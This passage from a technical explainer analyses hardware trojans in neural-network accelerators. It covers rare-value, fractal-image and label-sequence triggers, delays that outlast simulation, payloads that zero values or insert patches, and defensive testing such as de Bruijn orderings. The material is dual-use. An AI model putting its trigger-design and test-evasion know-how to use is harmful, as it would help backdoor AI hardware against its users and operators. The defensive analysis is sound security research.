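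Zeros and small values reduce the standard deviation, so a moderately large value can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. The next table shows the size of this effect for one value per frame. The second row is for a normal distribution centred on zero, after ReLU. The third is for the Laplace distribution, which engineers sometimes use to model feature-map values and which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

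| Distribution of the value | Firings a day beyond 3 standard deviations | Firings a day beyond 6 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7,000 | One in about 200 days |
| Normal, then ReLU | 41,000 | 120 |
| Laplace | 37,000 | 540 |

At three standard deviations, the bell curve is wrong by a factor of five or six. At six standard deviations, it predicts that the trigger will hardly ever fire, while the other two distributions predict hundreds of firings a day or close to it. An attacker who used the bell curve to choose a very rare value could easily end up with a trojan that fires often enough to be noticed.

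Networks differ in how heavy the tails of their internal values are. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) measured excess kurtosis, which tends to rise with the weight of the tails and is 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for a Laplace distribution. Three convolutional networks scored between 1.0 and 1.1, while ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, scored 0.12. These scores describe how images differ from others in their class, so they are only a rough guide to the distribution of a single raw value. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a layer with a score of 1.1, in a network trained on proteins, that produced several values more than six standard deviations from the mean. Among 100,000 samples of a normal signal, the largest value should be about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean.

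*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) provides some evidence for the bell curve in a narrower setting. It found that a neuron's values were approximately normal when all the inputs belonged to one concept. But a road camera records many kinds of scene. Suppose a neuron's value has a mean of 4 on the 1% of frames that contain a stop sign and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Across all frames, three standard deviations above the mean is about 3.3. About 77% of stop-sign frames exceed that limit, compared with only 0.05% of the others. A trigger set at this limit would mostly detect stop signs, and how often it fired would depend on how many were on the car's route.

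### Values that become extreme together

The second assumption also fails when a trigger monitors related values. If two normal values have a correlation of 0.5, both lie beyond three standard deviations about 420 times a day instead of 19. At a correlation of 0.9, the figure is about 3,200, so the second value does little to make the trigger rarer. Neighboring values in a feature map can easily be that strongly correlated.

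FeSHI's trigger counts don't fit a simple model in which the layer's 3,456 values are independent and equally likely to fall in the trigger range. The version that checks the whole layer fired on 5% to 10% of images, so under that model each value would fall in the range on at most one image in about 33,000. The version that checks a single value should then almost never have fired in five sets of 200 images, yet it fired up to five times in one set. Extreme values may cluster in the same images, or some positions may produce them far more often than others. Odetola and colleagues may also have chosen a different range for each version. The counts are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

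An attacker can avoid both assumptions by counting how often a candidate trigger fires on real data, as in SoWaF and FeSHI. However, a few hundred images are too few to measure a very low rate. *HAMLOCK* edits the network to make chosen neurons produce unusually large values when the attacker's pattern appears, so the trigger doesn't depend on values that are naturally rare.

### New weights, fewer bits or a different camera

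A trigger built into a circuit stays the same when engineers change the network or the camera. Its firing rate usually does not.

If retraining only lightly updates the network's weights, each neuron may still respond to much the same features, and the trigger may keep working. If the engineers train from scratch, the neuron in the watched position will probably respond to something else. The spread of the values can change too. *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026) compares a network that uses batch normalisation, which rescales values during training, with a design that omits it. At one stage the variance was 0.0999 in one network and 3.656 in the other, a roughly sixfold difference in standard deviation. If an attacker had set a limit at three standard deviations in the first network, ordinary values in the second would cross it on about 62% of frames. Retraining the same design would usually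 cause a smaller shift. Batch normalisation helps keep the mean and spread stable, but the paper notes that it does not guarantee a normal distribution.

Requantising changes how the chip stores each value, usually to save memory. If engineers double the step between neighboring codes, the chip stores a value as 50 instead of 100. A trigger that responds to a code that used to represent a value three standard deviations from a mean of zero now responds to a value six standard deviations away.

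Storing values in fewer bits can remove the trigger's range. Three bits give only eight codes, so engineers have to cut off extreme values. For a Laplace distribution, *Post-training 4-bit quantization of convolution networks for rapid-deployment* (2018) calculates that the average error is smallest when the cut-off is about 2.75 standard deviations from the mean. The top code then covers everything more than about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so a trigger meant for values between three and four standard deviations can no longer distinguish them from the others in that code. Depending on how the circuit compares codes, the trigger may never fire, or it may fire whenever the top code appears, which would be about 70,000 frames a day.

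A new camera can change how often the trigger fires even if the network and the number format stay the same. Suppose a first-layer value has no constant term and follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If the new camera makes every pixel 20% brighter, the value also grows by 20%, so a limit set at three standard deviations is now at 2.5, and firings rise from 7,000 to 32,000 a day. A camera that makes every pixel 20% darker reduces them to about 460. Software that evens out brightness would remove much of this effect, but an unfamiliar kind of picture can also change the shape of the distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, values near the output resembled the positive half of a normal distribution on familiar images and the positive half of a Laplace distribution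 on unfamiliar ones. The Laplace distribution's heavier tail would probably make a trigger set for large values fire more often.

None of these changes reliably disarms a trojan, but a defender who makes them for other reasons could rerun the acceptance tests afterwards, since a trigger that was too rare to find before may have become common. Some triggers, such as the pairwise comparisons in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, are less sensitive to such shifts because they give the same result if both values grow in proportion or change by the same amount.

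### A trigger signal that is often active

*Implicit Hardware Trojan*, by Das, Hasler and Haas, describes a design that a search for rarely active wires would miss, because its trigger signal is often active. The circuit's output changes only when a rare input arrives while that signal is active.

In a simple example, the Trojan replaces an OR gate with an XOR gate whenever the trigger signal is active. Both gates output 0 for the inputs 00 and 1 for 01 and 10, but for 11 the OR gate outputs 1 and the XOR gate outputs 0. If 11 seldom occurs at that gate, the swap usually has no effect.

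Das and colleagues altered two gates in a benchmark circuit that handles interrupt requests. With 50 input patterns, the two trigger signals were active 63% and 69% of the time without changing the output. When they deliberately supplied a rare pattern, the output became wrong. They did not test a neural network, but feature maps could contain similarly rare patterns. If a chip stores values from 0 to 255 in 8 bits, the top two bits are both 1 only for values of 192 or more, which may be rare in a feature map full of zeros and small numbers.

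Factory tests can easily miss the swap. The inputs 00, 01 and 10 are enough to reveal any single wire of an OR gate that is stuck at 0 or 1, so a test set for those defects does not have to include 11. Applying all four combinations to every gate would expose the altered one, provided the trigger signal was active then and the wrong bit reached an output the tester could see.

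## Triggers that recognise a special image

An attacker who wants to choose when the trojan fires would prefer a trigger that responds to a particular picture, such as a roadside poster or a T-shirt design, rather than to one rare number. According to Lee and colleagues, a good trigger image is unlikely to appear in standard testing, easy for the circuit to detect accurately, and not obviously malicious. Accurate detection is difficult because a circuit small enough to hide cannot do real image recognition, and the picture changes a lot before it reaches the chip.

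### Why a fixed marker fails

The camera adds noise, and software then usually rotates, crops or resizes the picture. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) follows a widescreen photograph through a typical sequence of steps. Software crops it to a square 1,080 pixels wide and shrinks that to 256 by 256. The memory controller then handles the picture 64 bytes at a time, and the paper treats each memory request as a piece of 8 by 8 pixels. At one byte per colour value, the picture makes 3,072 such pieces, each showing only a tiny part of the scene.

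In *Hardware Trojan in FPGA CNN Accelerator* (2018), Ye, Hu and Li proposed a simple trigger that checks certain pixels at fixed positions in the picture. Xu, Arafin and Qu report in their survey *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (2021) that these pixels also carry the wrong label the attacker wants, which the payload substitutes for the network's answer. They warn that screening inputs for unusual features does not cover triggers that occupy such a small part of the picture.

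A fixed marker works if the attacker can send the chip a finished image file of the right size. It is much less reliable when the image comes from a camera. Suppose the trigger requires exact values at four pixels, and camera noise has a standard deviation of two brightness levels. Each pixel keeps its exact value about 20% of the time, so all four do in only about one picture in 660. If software then cuts a 256-pixel square at random from a 300-pixel one, only one of the 2,025 possible crops puts the marker where the circuit checks for it. Resizing also changes pixel values. When software halves a picture's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, a single white pixel on black turns dark grey.

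The attacker could tolerate the noise by letting each pixel differ from its target by up to ten levels. But four random pixels would then match about 200,000 times more often, and cropping would still move the marker.

### Finding the picture in the memory traffic

Zhao and colleagues put their trojan in the memory controller and triggered it with a geometric pattern instead of fixed pixels. *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extended the design with harder tests and a second payload. In both papers the attacker supplies the controller as an IP block, everyone else in the supply chain is honest, and the attacker does not know which network the chip will run.

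The trojan first has to find the input image among the data passing through the controller, most of which is weights and feature maps. Hu and colleagues simulated several image-recognition networks and found that the input image made up less than 1% of the data read from external memory. A trojan that checked all the data would waste energy and have over 100 times as many chances to trigger by accident.

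A trojan can predict when a new image will arrive by recognising the network's last layer, because the accelerator must fetch a new image once that layer has finished. In most image classifiers the last layer is fully connected, meaning that every output depends on every input, and it reads many weights to produce a few scores. Suppose the last layer of the stop-sign network turns 4,096 values into scores for 43 kinds of sign. It reads about 180,000 numbers and writes 43, or roughly 4,200 reads per write. The first layer reads about 3,500 numbers and writes 16,384, or about one read for every five writes. The ratio of reads to writes therefore falls sharply when a new image arrives.

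Hu and colleagues looked for this collapse in simulations of three accelerator designs running several networks. The ratio fell by a factor of tens of thousands or more after the last layer but changed little between most other layers. All of these networks ended in a fully connected layer. Some networks that label every pixel of an image don't end in one, so the method might fail on them. It might also work poorly in a phone or car chip whose memory controller serves other processors, since their reads and writes would mix with the accelerator's.

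A defender can disguise these patterns. Zhao and colleagues mention oblivious RAM, which hides all memory access patterns, but consider it too slow for accelerators. Lee and colleagues review methods with less overhead, which shuffle accesses around layer boundaries, split layers into smaller ones or add dummy requests. Engineers developed these methods to stop spies from copying a network's design, but they could also disrupt this trojan's trigger, as long as the infected controller doesn't do the disguising itself.

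Encryption would be a stronger obstacle if the host processor and the accelerator encrypted all data before it reached the controller, because the trojan would have no pattern to recognise. If they also attached a cryptographic check to each block, as in some designs that Lee and colleagues describe, any value the trojan altered would fail the check. Encryption inside the controller would not provide this protection.

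### A pattern that repeats at every scale

Once the trojan has found the picture, it checks for pieces that resemble one another. The circuit converts each piece to pure black and white and measures the share that is black. The first piece with a suitable share becomes the reference. The circuit then counts later pieces that match the reference almost pixel for pixel, and activates the payload when there are enough matches. A piece's position in the picture does not affect matching, so cropping removes some matches but leaves the rest intact.

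Two random black-and-white pieces of 64 pixels differ in four or fewer pixels with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. In a photograph, though, every piece of clear sky may turn completely white, so these pieces would all match. The check on the share of black pixels can exclude them.

An ordinary repeating pattern is a poor trigger because resizing can remove its mix of black and white. If software enlarges a chequerboard until each square is much bigger than a piece, most pieces become solid black or solid white. If it shrinks the chequerboard far enough, the squares blur into grey. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose a fractal, a shape built from smaller copies of itself. Their example is a Sierpinski pattern, and the source they cite for it describes the Sierpinski carpet. The carpet is made by dividing a black square into nine equal squares, removing the middle one, and repeating the process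 on each remaining square. Shrinking the carpet to a third of its width gives the same picture without its finest holes, so pieces with a suitable mix of black and white remain available over a wide range of sizes.

### Cropping, rotation and blur

Zhao and colleagues reported 100% trigger success after blurring, resizing, random cropping and rotation by up to 5 degrees. Hu and colleagues ran harder tests, starting from a trigger image 900 pixels wide.

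| Change to the trigger image | Trigger success |
|---|---|
| Random crop to 800 pixels | About 100% |
| Random crop to 256 pixels | About 89% |
| Resize to 300 pixels, then crop to 256 | About 95% |
| Random rotation, up to 20 degrees | 100% |
| Random rotation, up to 40 degrees | 97.3% |
| Blur, radius up to 5 | Almost 100% |
| Crop to 800, rotation up to 20 degrees and blur | Close to 100% |
| Crop to 256, rotation up to 40 degrees and blur | 91% |

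The small crop does the most damage, probably because it keeps only about 8% of the picture's area. The heaviest combination scored slightly higher than that crop alone. Rotation and blur are unlikely to have helped, so differences of two or three points probably mean little.

The resizing test may have been easy, because if the image was a Sierpinski carpet, shrinking it from 900 pixels to 300 reproduces the pattern. Shrinking it to 400 pixels would have been more informative.

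Hu and colleagues call one test "Gaussian noise" but describe it by a radius, as one would describe blur. Blur smooths an image, whereas noise, such as the grain in a dark photograph, changes pixels individually and could prevent a match that depends on nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues also made every change in software, to a digital image. A moving camera filming a printed poster would also pick up glare, shadow and perspective distortion, which makes the pattern smaller on one side than on the other.

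The tests also appear to have used images made up entirely of the trigger pattern. A 256-by-256 frame has 1,024 pieces in each colour, and a poster covering 2% of the frame would occupy only about 20 of them. To detect the poster, the trojan would have to activate on far fewer matches, so many more ordinary pictures would also trigger it.

### Zeros and patches

Once triggered, the payload stays active for a preset period. This helps an attacker whose target combines several video frames before acting, since the payload can corrupt all of them.

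The simpler payload sets random feature-map values to zero as the controller writes them to memory. Both papers emulated it in PyTorch, a neural-network library, using ImageNet photographs. When 30% of the values in the convolutional layers were set to zero, a ResNet classifier's accuracy fell by 95%. The effect is severe, even though many of the network's values are zero anyway, because the damage accumulates from layer to layer. If each value has a 70% chance of surviving, a chain of ten values in successive layers survives less than 3% of the time. In the fully connected layers near the output, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of zeros, so an attacker could choose a milder effect there.

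Hu and colleagues added a payload that pushes the network towards a particular wrong answer. Storing a replacement picture of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 0.085 mm², or 9% of the memory controller's area, which would be hard to hide. Shrinking the replacement to 32 pixels or fewer reduced success almost to zero. Hu and colleagues instead stored a 16-by-16-pixel adversarial patch, a small image computed to dominate a network's decision. The patch alone produced the chosen answer less than 2% of the time. When the payload also blanked the area around the patch, success rose to over 80% on the four networks used to compute the patches and over 60% on four others.

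The second group supports the claim that the attacker need not know the exact network, but all eight networks sorted pictures into the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. A patch computed to make them classify a picture as a toaster would be of little use against a network that classifies road signs. An attacker who wants a particular error therefore still has to know what the chip will be used for, while one who uses the payload that writes zeros does not.

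The patch payload changes the image as it travels to the processing elements but not the copy in memory. An investigator who later examined the stored image would find the trigger pattern but no patch.

### How large it is, and how much anyone has built

Hu and colleagues described the trojan in a hardware language and used standard design software to estimate its area for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. They compared this area with the areas of a memory controller and a 331 mm² accelerator similar to Google's first Tensor Processing Unit.

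| Version | Area | Share of the memory controller | Share of the whole accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes zeros | 807 µm² | 0.09% | 0.00024% |
| Inserts a patch | 2,161 µm² | 0.24% | 0.00065% |

The trojan's share of the controller is very small, but it is nearly 400 times larger than its share of the accelerator's area. The controller share is more relevant to an inspector who suspects that block. Zhao and colleagues estimated the controller's area for a 22-nanometre process, and Hu and colleagues use the same figure. A controller made at 28 nanometres would be larger, perhaps by 60%, so the trojan's share of it would be lower than the table shows.

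Neither project produced a chip. Hu and colleagues studied the memory traffic in a simulator, ran the trigger in software on preprocessed images, and emulated the payloads separately. Each part looks plausible, but the experiments did not show a complete trojan finding an image in live traffic, recognising it and corrupting the result in time.

Ahmed and colleagues ran their image-counting trojan on an FPGA board but left input-dependent triggers to future work. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a trigger image. In a spiking network, neurons exchange brief pulses, and this trojan activates when one neuron produces a particular sequence of them. Software took about two minutes to compute a 15-millisecond visual input that causes the sequence. On an FPGA that recognised the four suits of playing cards, the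 active trojan cut accuracy from 85% to 25%, no better than guessing, and needed only 0.14% more lookup tables.

### The 256 photographs

Both papers also tested how often ordinary images activate the trigger, using 1,281,167 photographs from ImageNet and 60,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

The basic version fired on ImageNet at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ (0.02%), or about 256 photographs. Zhao and colleagues give the rate as 0.2% in their text, but this is almost certainly an error, because their table gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ and Hu and colleagues give 0.02% in both their text and their table.

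The trigger never fired on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. At a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, it should have fired about 12 times in each set, and the probability of no firings in a given set would be about six in a million, so chance doesn't explain the result. Unless the researchers enlarged the pictures first, they may have had too few pieces to reach the required number of matches. A CIFAR-10 picture contains only 48 pieces and an MNIST digit about 12, compared with 3,072 in a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. If so, the lack of firings on these sets is poor evidence that larger photographs are safe.

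The stricter version looks for two different kinds of repeated piece and fires only if it finds enough of both. It did not fire on any of the 1,281,167 ImageNet photographs. By the 3/N rule, this shows only that its firing rate on such photographs is probably below 2.3 × 10⁻⁶.

Both papers predict a much lower rate than that. If the two checks were independent, the rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ squared, or 4 × 10⁻⁸. They probably aren't, since a photograph with one kind of repeated piece, such as floor tiles, probably contains others. The measurements cannot show whether the rate is much lower than the upper bound, because even at that bound only about 1% of the 256 photographs that fired the basic version would also fire the stricter one, and seeing none would not be very surprising.

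The next table applies these rates to the 10,000 cameras from the earlier example, assuming that their frames resemble ImageNet photographs.

| Version and rate | Expected firings on ImageNet | One camera | 10,000 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, as measured | 256 | About 520 a day | 5.2 million a day |
| Stricter, at the upper bound | 3 | About 6 a day | About 61,000 a day |
| Stricter, if the checks are independent | 0.05 | One every 10 days | About 1,000 a day |

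The basic version would be a poor choice for an attacker because each camera would fail hundreds of times a day, each time for the payload's preset period. Even on the most favourable estimate, the stricter version is better suited to a short attack on one camera than to a trojan in a mass-market product.

Raptis and colleagues give much weaker evidence that their trigger is rare. Their pulse sequence never occurred in 1,341 recordings of hand gestures, which puts an upper bound of about 0.2% per recording on its rate. This bound is nearly 1,000 times looser than the one for the stricter memory trojan.

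### Blinds, fabrics and test charts

Neither paper describes the 256 photographs. The circuit counts similar small pieces and does not check whether the picture is a fractal, so the photographs may all have contained many such pieces.

Suppose a camera points straight at a surface whose pattern repeats every 10 pixels in both directions. The pieces are 8 pixels wide, so the pattern lines up with them every 40 pixels, or every fifth piece. One piece in 25 is then an exact copy of the reference, which makes about 41 copies in each colour of a 256-by-256 picture. A pattern that repeats every 12 pixels gives about 114. Vertical stripes are worse because every piece also matches the pieces directly above and below it. Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels would produce about 205 copies.

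Tiles, woven fabric, window blinds, brickwork and perforated metal are therefore all candidates, as are the gratings and chequerboards on camera test charts. Printed or dithered images could be even better matches, because they often imitate grey with a small repeated pattern of dots. These are predictions from the design, and nobody appears to have tested them. Perspective would stop many real scenes from matching, because floor tiles look smaller further away, but it would not affect a flat chart held square to the camera.

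Common software stores an image in memory row by row, so 64 neighboring bytes would often form a thin strip rather than a square. This would change which harmless pictures fire the trigger, although vertical stripes would still be likely to do so. Hu and colleagues argue that their trigger works with different memory layouts but give no separate results for them.

A camera's surroundings could therefore matter more than the trojan's average firing rate on ImageNet. The trojan might never fire by accident in a camera over a country road. In a camera inspecting cloth in a factory, it might fire all day, and the constant errors would soon draw attention to the chip.

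The attacker can reduce accidental firings by requiring more matches or closer ones, but the trigger image then has to be clearer. Hu and colleagues report that the stricter version reduced accidental firings while keeping a high success rate on trigger images. A full-frame fractal can easily pass a second check because it has many kinds of repeated piece, but a small, distant or badly lit copy is more likely to fail. The published tests used large trigger images and general photographs, so they do not show how the trojan would behave with a small poster on one side of the frame and a striped awning on the other.

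A defender can exploit the same weakness. Running a few thousand images of stripes, grids, dots and fractals at many sizes, and comparing the outputs with those of a reference model, would probably test for this trojan better than another million photographs. It would do little to detect a trojan triggered by a fixed pixel marker, because an attacker can place the marker in any picture.

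## Triggers that need a sequence of inputs

The fractal trigger relies on a pattern that is rare within a single picture, so a piece of striped cloth can activate it by accident. A trigger with a little memory can instead spread its condition over several inputs. Each input can be ordinary because only their order has to be rare.

### A combination lock that opens to ordinary digits

Suppose an accelerator reads handwritten digits, and all ten digits are equally common. A circuit that responds to a 7 would fire on about one image in ten, while one that responds only to a particular sequence of eight digits would fire on about one in 100 million, if the digits are independent. The second circuit only needs to store how many digits of the sequence it has matched so far, a number from 0 to 8, which fits in four bits of memory.

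A search for rarely active wires would not flag the parts that detect each digit, because they are often active. It might flag the memory, because the bits that record the later steps hardly ever change. In this example, the count reaches 4 only about once in 10,000 images.

Timis and Valachi (2022), in *Analysis of a Sequential Hardware Trojan*, describe such triggers as state machines, circuits that move between a fixed set of states depending on their inputs. Their example is a railway signal with two buttons and two lights, where one sequence of presses turns on the green light and another turns on the red. The trojan adds states that the signal can reach only through unusual changes in the button inputs, and the last of these states turns on both lights at once. Their measure of the circuit's cost doubled from 40 to 80, although part of the increase may come from the different types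 of memory element in the two versions. Timis and Valachi rely on real buttons flickering between on and off when pressed to produce the unusual inputs, so a bad button could activate the trojan with no attacker present.

The firing rate depends heavily on whether the trigger keeps its place after a wrong digit or goes back to the start. Timis and Valachi mention both possibilities. If it keeps its place, each of the eight steps takes ten images on average, so the trojan fires after about 80 images, or less than three seconds of video, which is too soon for the trigger to be useful. If it goes back to the start, the trojan needs about 100 million images to fire.

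### Values, images and labels

The events in a sequence can be numbers on the chip's wires, whole images, or the network's own answers.

Exact numerical values are the easiest for a circuit to check, but an attacker who works through a camera can't control them precisely. With the camera noise from the earlier example, a pixel keeps its exact value about 20% of the time, so a sequence of eight exact pixel values would arrive unchanged about once in 390,000 attempts. Such a trigger suits an attacker who can send digital files directly to the chip.

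*Stealthy and Flexible Trojan in Deep Learning Framework* demonstrates an attack on the software library that runs a neural network. The trigger is a specific sequence of clean images, with no sticker or marker added to any of them. The attack does not change the network's parameters or its answer for any single clean image, so, according to the paper, existing backdoor defenses cannot detect it. A hardware version would need a small circuit that recognises each image after cropping, resizing and noise, which is difficult, as the fractal trojan shows.

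Using the network's answers avoids this difficulty, because the network does the recognition. A label from ten classes takes four bits, compared with 3,072 numbers for a small colour photograph. The attacker can hold up ordinary pictures in poor light, and the trigger works as long as the network still recognises them. If the network gets each picture right 95% of the time, all eight labels come out right in about 66% of attempts, and at 99% in about 92%, and the attacker can try again after a failure.

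Liu, Ye and colleagues (2020) proposed a trojan triggered by a sequence of inputs in *Sequence Triggered Hardware Trojan in Neural Network Accelerator*. According to a short description in the survey by Xu and colleagues, the trigger responds to a sequence with properties the attacker has chosen, such as "a particular order of labels", and the payload then replaces the network's answer with a wrong label. The survey does not report the sequence length, circuit size or firing rate, so it supports the idea but not any estimate of how well the trojan worked. Xu and colleagues add that screening inputs for unusual features can miss a small pixel marker and does not cover sequential triggers.

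A trigger that reads labels should also survive many of the changes that disrupt a rare-value trigger. The label for "stop" will usually keep the same code when engineers retrain the network, store its values in fewer bits or fit a new camera. But if they renumber the classes, the attacker's sequence will correspond to different pictures.

### Adding a delay

A counter can delay the payload after the sequence is complete. Each extra bit in the counter doubles the longest possible delay. On a chip that runs at 100 million cycles a second, a 32-bit counter can delay the payload for up to 43 seconds, a 40-bit counter for up to three hours and a 48-bit counter for up to about 33 days.

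Simulation is much slower than a real chip, so even a short delay can outlast a test. A simulator running 10,000 clock cycles a second would cover about six billion cycles in a week, or one minute of the chip's operation. Even if the test data contained the right sequence, the simulation could easily end before the payload did anything.

A delay makes accidental firings harder to explain, because an engineer who studies the frames just before a failure will find nothing relevant if the sequence arrived an hour earlier. It does not make them rarer, since every completed sequence still leads to the payload. A delay also gives the attacker less control over timing. Switching off the power normally clears the counter, so a month-long delay would never finish in a car that is switched off every night.

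### A digit reader that failed after a week of silence

In 2021, Chen and colleagues combined a sequence trigger with a delay in a trojan for a small circuit that recognises MNIST digits. The circuit has two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. After a specific sequence of inputs, the trojan counts a preset number of clock cycles, and the payload then affects every later image.

The convolution circuit receives pixel values from the chip's memory along nine paths and weights along another. Most of the payloads connect one or more of these paths to the wrong data. On average, the trojans added 0.4% to the circuit's area and 0.33% to its power consumption, and they did not slow it down.

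To measure the damage, Chen and colleagues activated each trojan deliberately and ran 5,000 images.

| What the payload does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No trojan | 99.64% |
| Replaces one pixel path | 96.96% |
| Replaces five pixel paths | 45.42% |
| Replaces all nine pixel paths | 11.4% |
| Replaces the weight path | 6.32% |
| Leaks the weights | 99.64% |

Chen and colleagues call the accuracy with one altered path "still acceptable", but the alteration raises the number of wrong answers from 18 to 152 in 5,000 images. A customer who knew the clean circuit's accuracy would probably notice the drop, but a customer who had only been promised "over 95%" accuracy would not.

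The two lowest figures suggest different kinds of failure. The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of MNIST's test images, so the circuit with nine altered paths may have answered "1" every time. The circuit with wrong weights did worse than it would be expected to do by always giving the same answer, since even the rarest digit makes up about 9% of the images. Its answers probably still depended on the image but were usually wrong.

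The leaking version copies the network's weights and constant terms to extra output wires while the network continues to classify digits. The circuit stores both in the same memory and reads them at alternate stages, so a single illegal connection can leak them all. Accuracy tests cannot find this trojan, even if the trigger fires during the test, because the leak does not change the network's answers. The extra wires could expose it if an engineer questioned their purpose. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical study on security verification and assessment of neural network accelerator*, made the leak harder to spot by encoding the stolen data in the circuit's output. They built six trojans and report an overhead below 1.5% for most.

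The 2021 team also tested whether ordinary simulation would fire the trigger by feeding the circuit randomly chosen images for seven days. The trigger never fired, but the paper doesn't give the number of images, the length of the sequence or the length of the delay. If the simulator handled one image a second, the run covered about 600,000 images, and the 3/N rule puts the firing rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per image. At that rate, a camera running at 30 frames a second could still fire the trigger up to about 13 times a day. The sequence may also have occurred so late in the run that the simulation stopped before the delay ended. Or it may contain values that no picture of a digit produces, in which case a longer run of the same test would not have fired the trigger either. Formal verification, which doesn't depend on firing the trigger by chance, did expose the trojans.

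### Eight labels at 30 frames a second

The firing rate of a label sequence is easy to calculate if every frame is independent and all ten labels are equally likely. Each new frame completes a new window of eight frames, so

probability per window: (1/10)⁸ = 10⁻⁸

firings a day: 2,592,000 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.026, or one in about 39 days

Across 10,000 cameras, that comes to about 260 accidental firings a day.

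Real video breaks the assumption of independence, because a car that stops at a junction may film the same sign for hundreds of frames. Suppose each scene keeps its label for 60 frames on average, or two seconds, and any of the other nine labels is then equally likely to follow. From one frame to the next, the label stays the same with probability 59/60 and changes to one particular other label with probability 1/540. The calculation now depends on which eight labels the attacker chose:

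eight labels, each different from the last: 1/10 × (1/540)⁷ ≈ 7 × 10⁻²¹

four of one label, then four of another: 1/10 × (59/60)⁶ × 1/540 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁴

the same label eight times: 1/10 × (59/60)⁷ ≈ 0.089

| Sequence | Firings if frames are independent | Firings in video with two-second scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight labels, each different from the last | One in 39 days | One in about 140 billion years |
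| Four of one label, then four of another | One in 39 days | About 430 a day |
| The same label eight times | One in 39 days | About 230,000 matching windows a day |

The 230,000 matches would come from about 3,800 separate scenes. The exact figures depend on the assumed scene length, but the gap between the rows is large enough to show that the choice of labels matters more than how many there are.

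The model also leaves out flicker, in which a network's output for a blurred sign may switch back and forth between two labels. If each frame received one of the two labels at random, a trigger that needs them to alternate for eight frames would match one window in 256. Less than ten seconds of such footage would typically be enough to fire it, although the same sequence would be almost impossible according to the table.

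An attacker would also struggle to produce eight different labels in eight successive frames, because that means changing the picture in front of the camera every thirtieth of a second. A more practical trigger would ignore repeats and respond only when the label changes. The attacker could then hold up eight cards for two seconds each. In the same model, a camera records 43,200 scenes a day, and the last eight match the sequence with probability

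1/10 × (1/9)⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸

The trigger would then fire by accident about once every three years on a single camera, or about nine times a day across 10,000 cameras. Flicker would add false changes and could spoil the attacker's sequence. A second camera sharing the accelerator could also spoil it, because its frames would fall between the attacker's.

### Shuffled images and fresh starts

A test that resets the circuit before every image can never fire one of these triggers, no matter how many images it runs. The automatic check in FINN has this flaw, and Ahmed and colleagues exploited it with triggers that simply count images. Running one image at a time without a reset can fire these triggers, but only if the trojan's memory keeps its contents between runs.

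Shuffling the test images can also hide a sequence trigger. Testers often shuffle to avoid long blocks of one class, which makes successive labels nearly independent. In a shuffled set of 10,000 digits, any particular sequence of eight labels has about a 0.01% chance of appearing. That includes the sequence with four of one label and four of another, which would fire the trojan hundreds of times a day on the video described above. The trojan could therefore pass the acceptance test and then fire on the first morning of use. An unshuffled test that runs all the 0s, then all the 1s and so on would quickly fire a trigger based on repeated labels, but it would never produce eight different labels in a row.

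Repeating the test in the same order only presents the same windows of eight images again, but reordering the images creates new windows without new photographs. A defender can also arrange the images in a de Bruijn sequence, in which every possible run of eight labels appears exactly once. With ten labels, the sequence contains 100 million images, which an accelerator processing 1,000 images a second would finish in about 28 hours. Random orders would need about 300 million images, or three and a half days, for a 95% chance of firing the trigger.

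The attacker can respond by using a longer sequence. There are a trillion possible sequences of twelve labels, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 32 years, while the attacker only has to hold up four more cards. Delaying the Trojan's effect also undermines the test, because the tester has to keep checking answers long after the right sequence has gone by.

### When the payload stays on

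After the trigger fires, the payload can affect one image or all the images that follow. Chen and colleagues count the second option, continuous attack, as a strength of their design, but it also makes the trojan much easier to notice.

Each of the three payloads in Ahmed and colleagues' image-counting trojans has two versions that can be compared directly. One acts on every fifth image, and the other starts at the fifth image and stays on. Without a trojan, the MNIST network scored 92.96% and the CIFAR-10 network scored 84.19%.

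| Payload | MNIST, every fifth image | MNIST, stays on | CIFAR-10, every fifth image | CIFAR-10, stays on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces every answer to one class | 76.20% | 10.12% | 69.80% | 10.00% |
| Swaps the scores of two classes | 89.67% | 74.74% | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Lowers the score of one class | 91.43% | 84.33% | 83.29% | 78.84% |

The figures for occasional firing follow from a simple average. If the payload is active on a fraction f of images, then

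overall accuracy = (1 − f) × clean accuracy + f × accuracy while active

If the first payload acts on one-fifth of MNIST images (f = 1/5), the calculated accuracy is 76.4%, close to the measured 76.2%. If the same payload acted on one image in 1,000, it would lower accuracy by 0.08 points, which no ordinary accuracy test would detect.

A payload that stays on soon lowers average accuracy enough to be noticed. Once the first payload is active, the digit reader outputs "3" for every image, and an operator could see that something was wrong without labelled images. If all digits are equally common, a working reader would output ten 3s in a row for about one in ten billion sets of ten images. Swapping two classes is less obvious because the other eight still work, but a customer who checked each class separately would find two of them almost always wrong.

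As a compromise, an attacker can make the payload last for a preset period, as in the fractal trojan. Two seconds would cover the 60 frames in which a passing stop sign appears, and the network would then return to giving correct answers. Restarting the chip normally clears the trojan's memory, so a technician who restarts the device after a run of strange answers may find it working correctly, even if the payload was designed to stay on.

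## Triggers divided between the model and the chip

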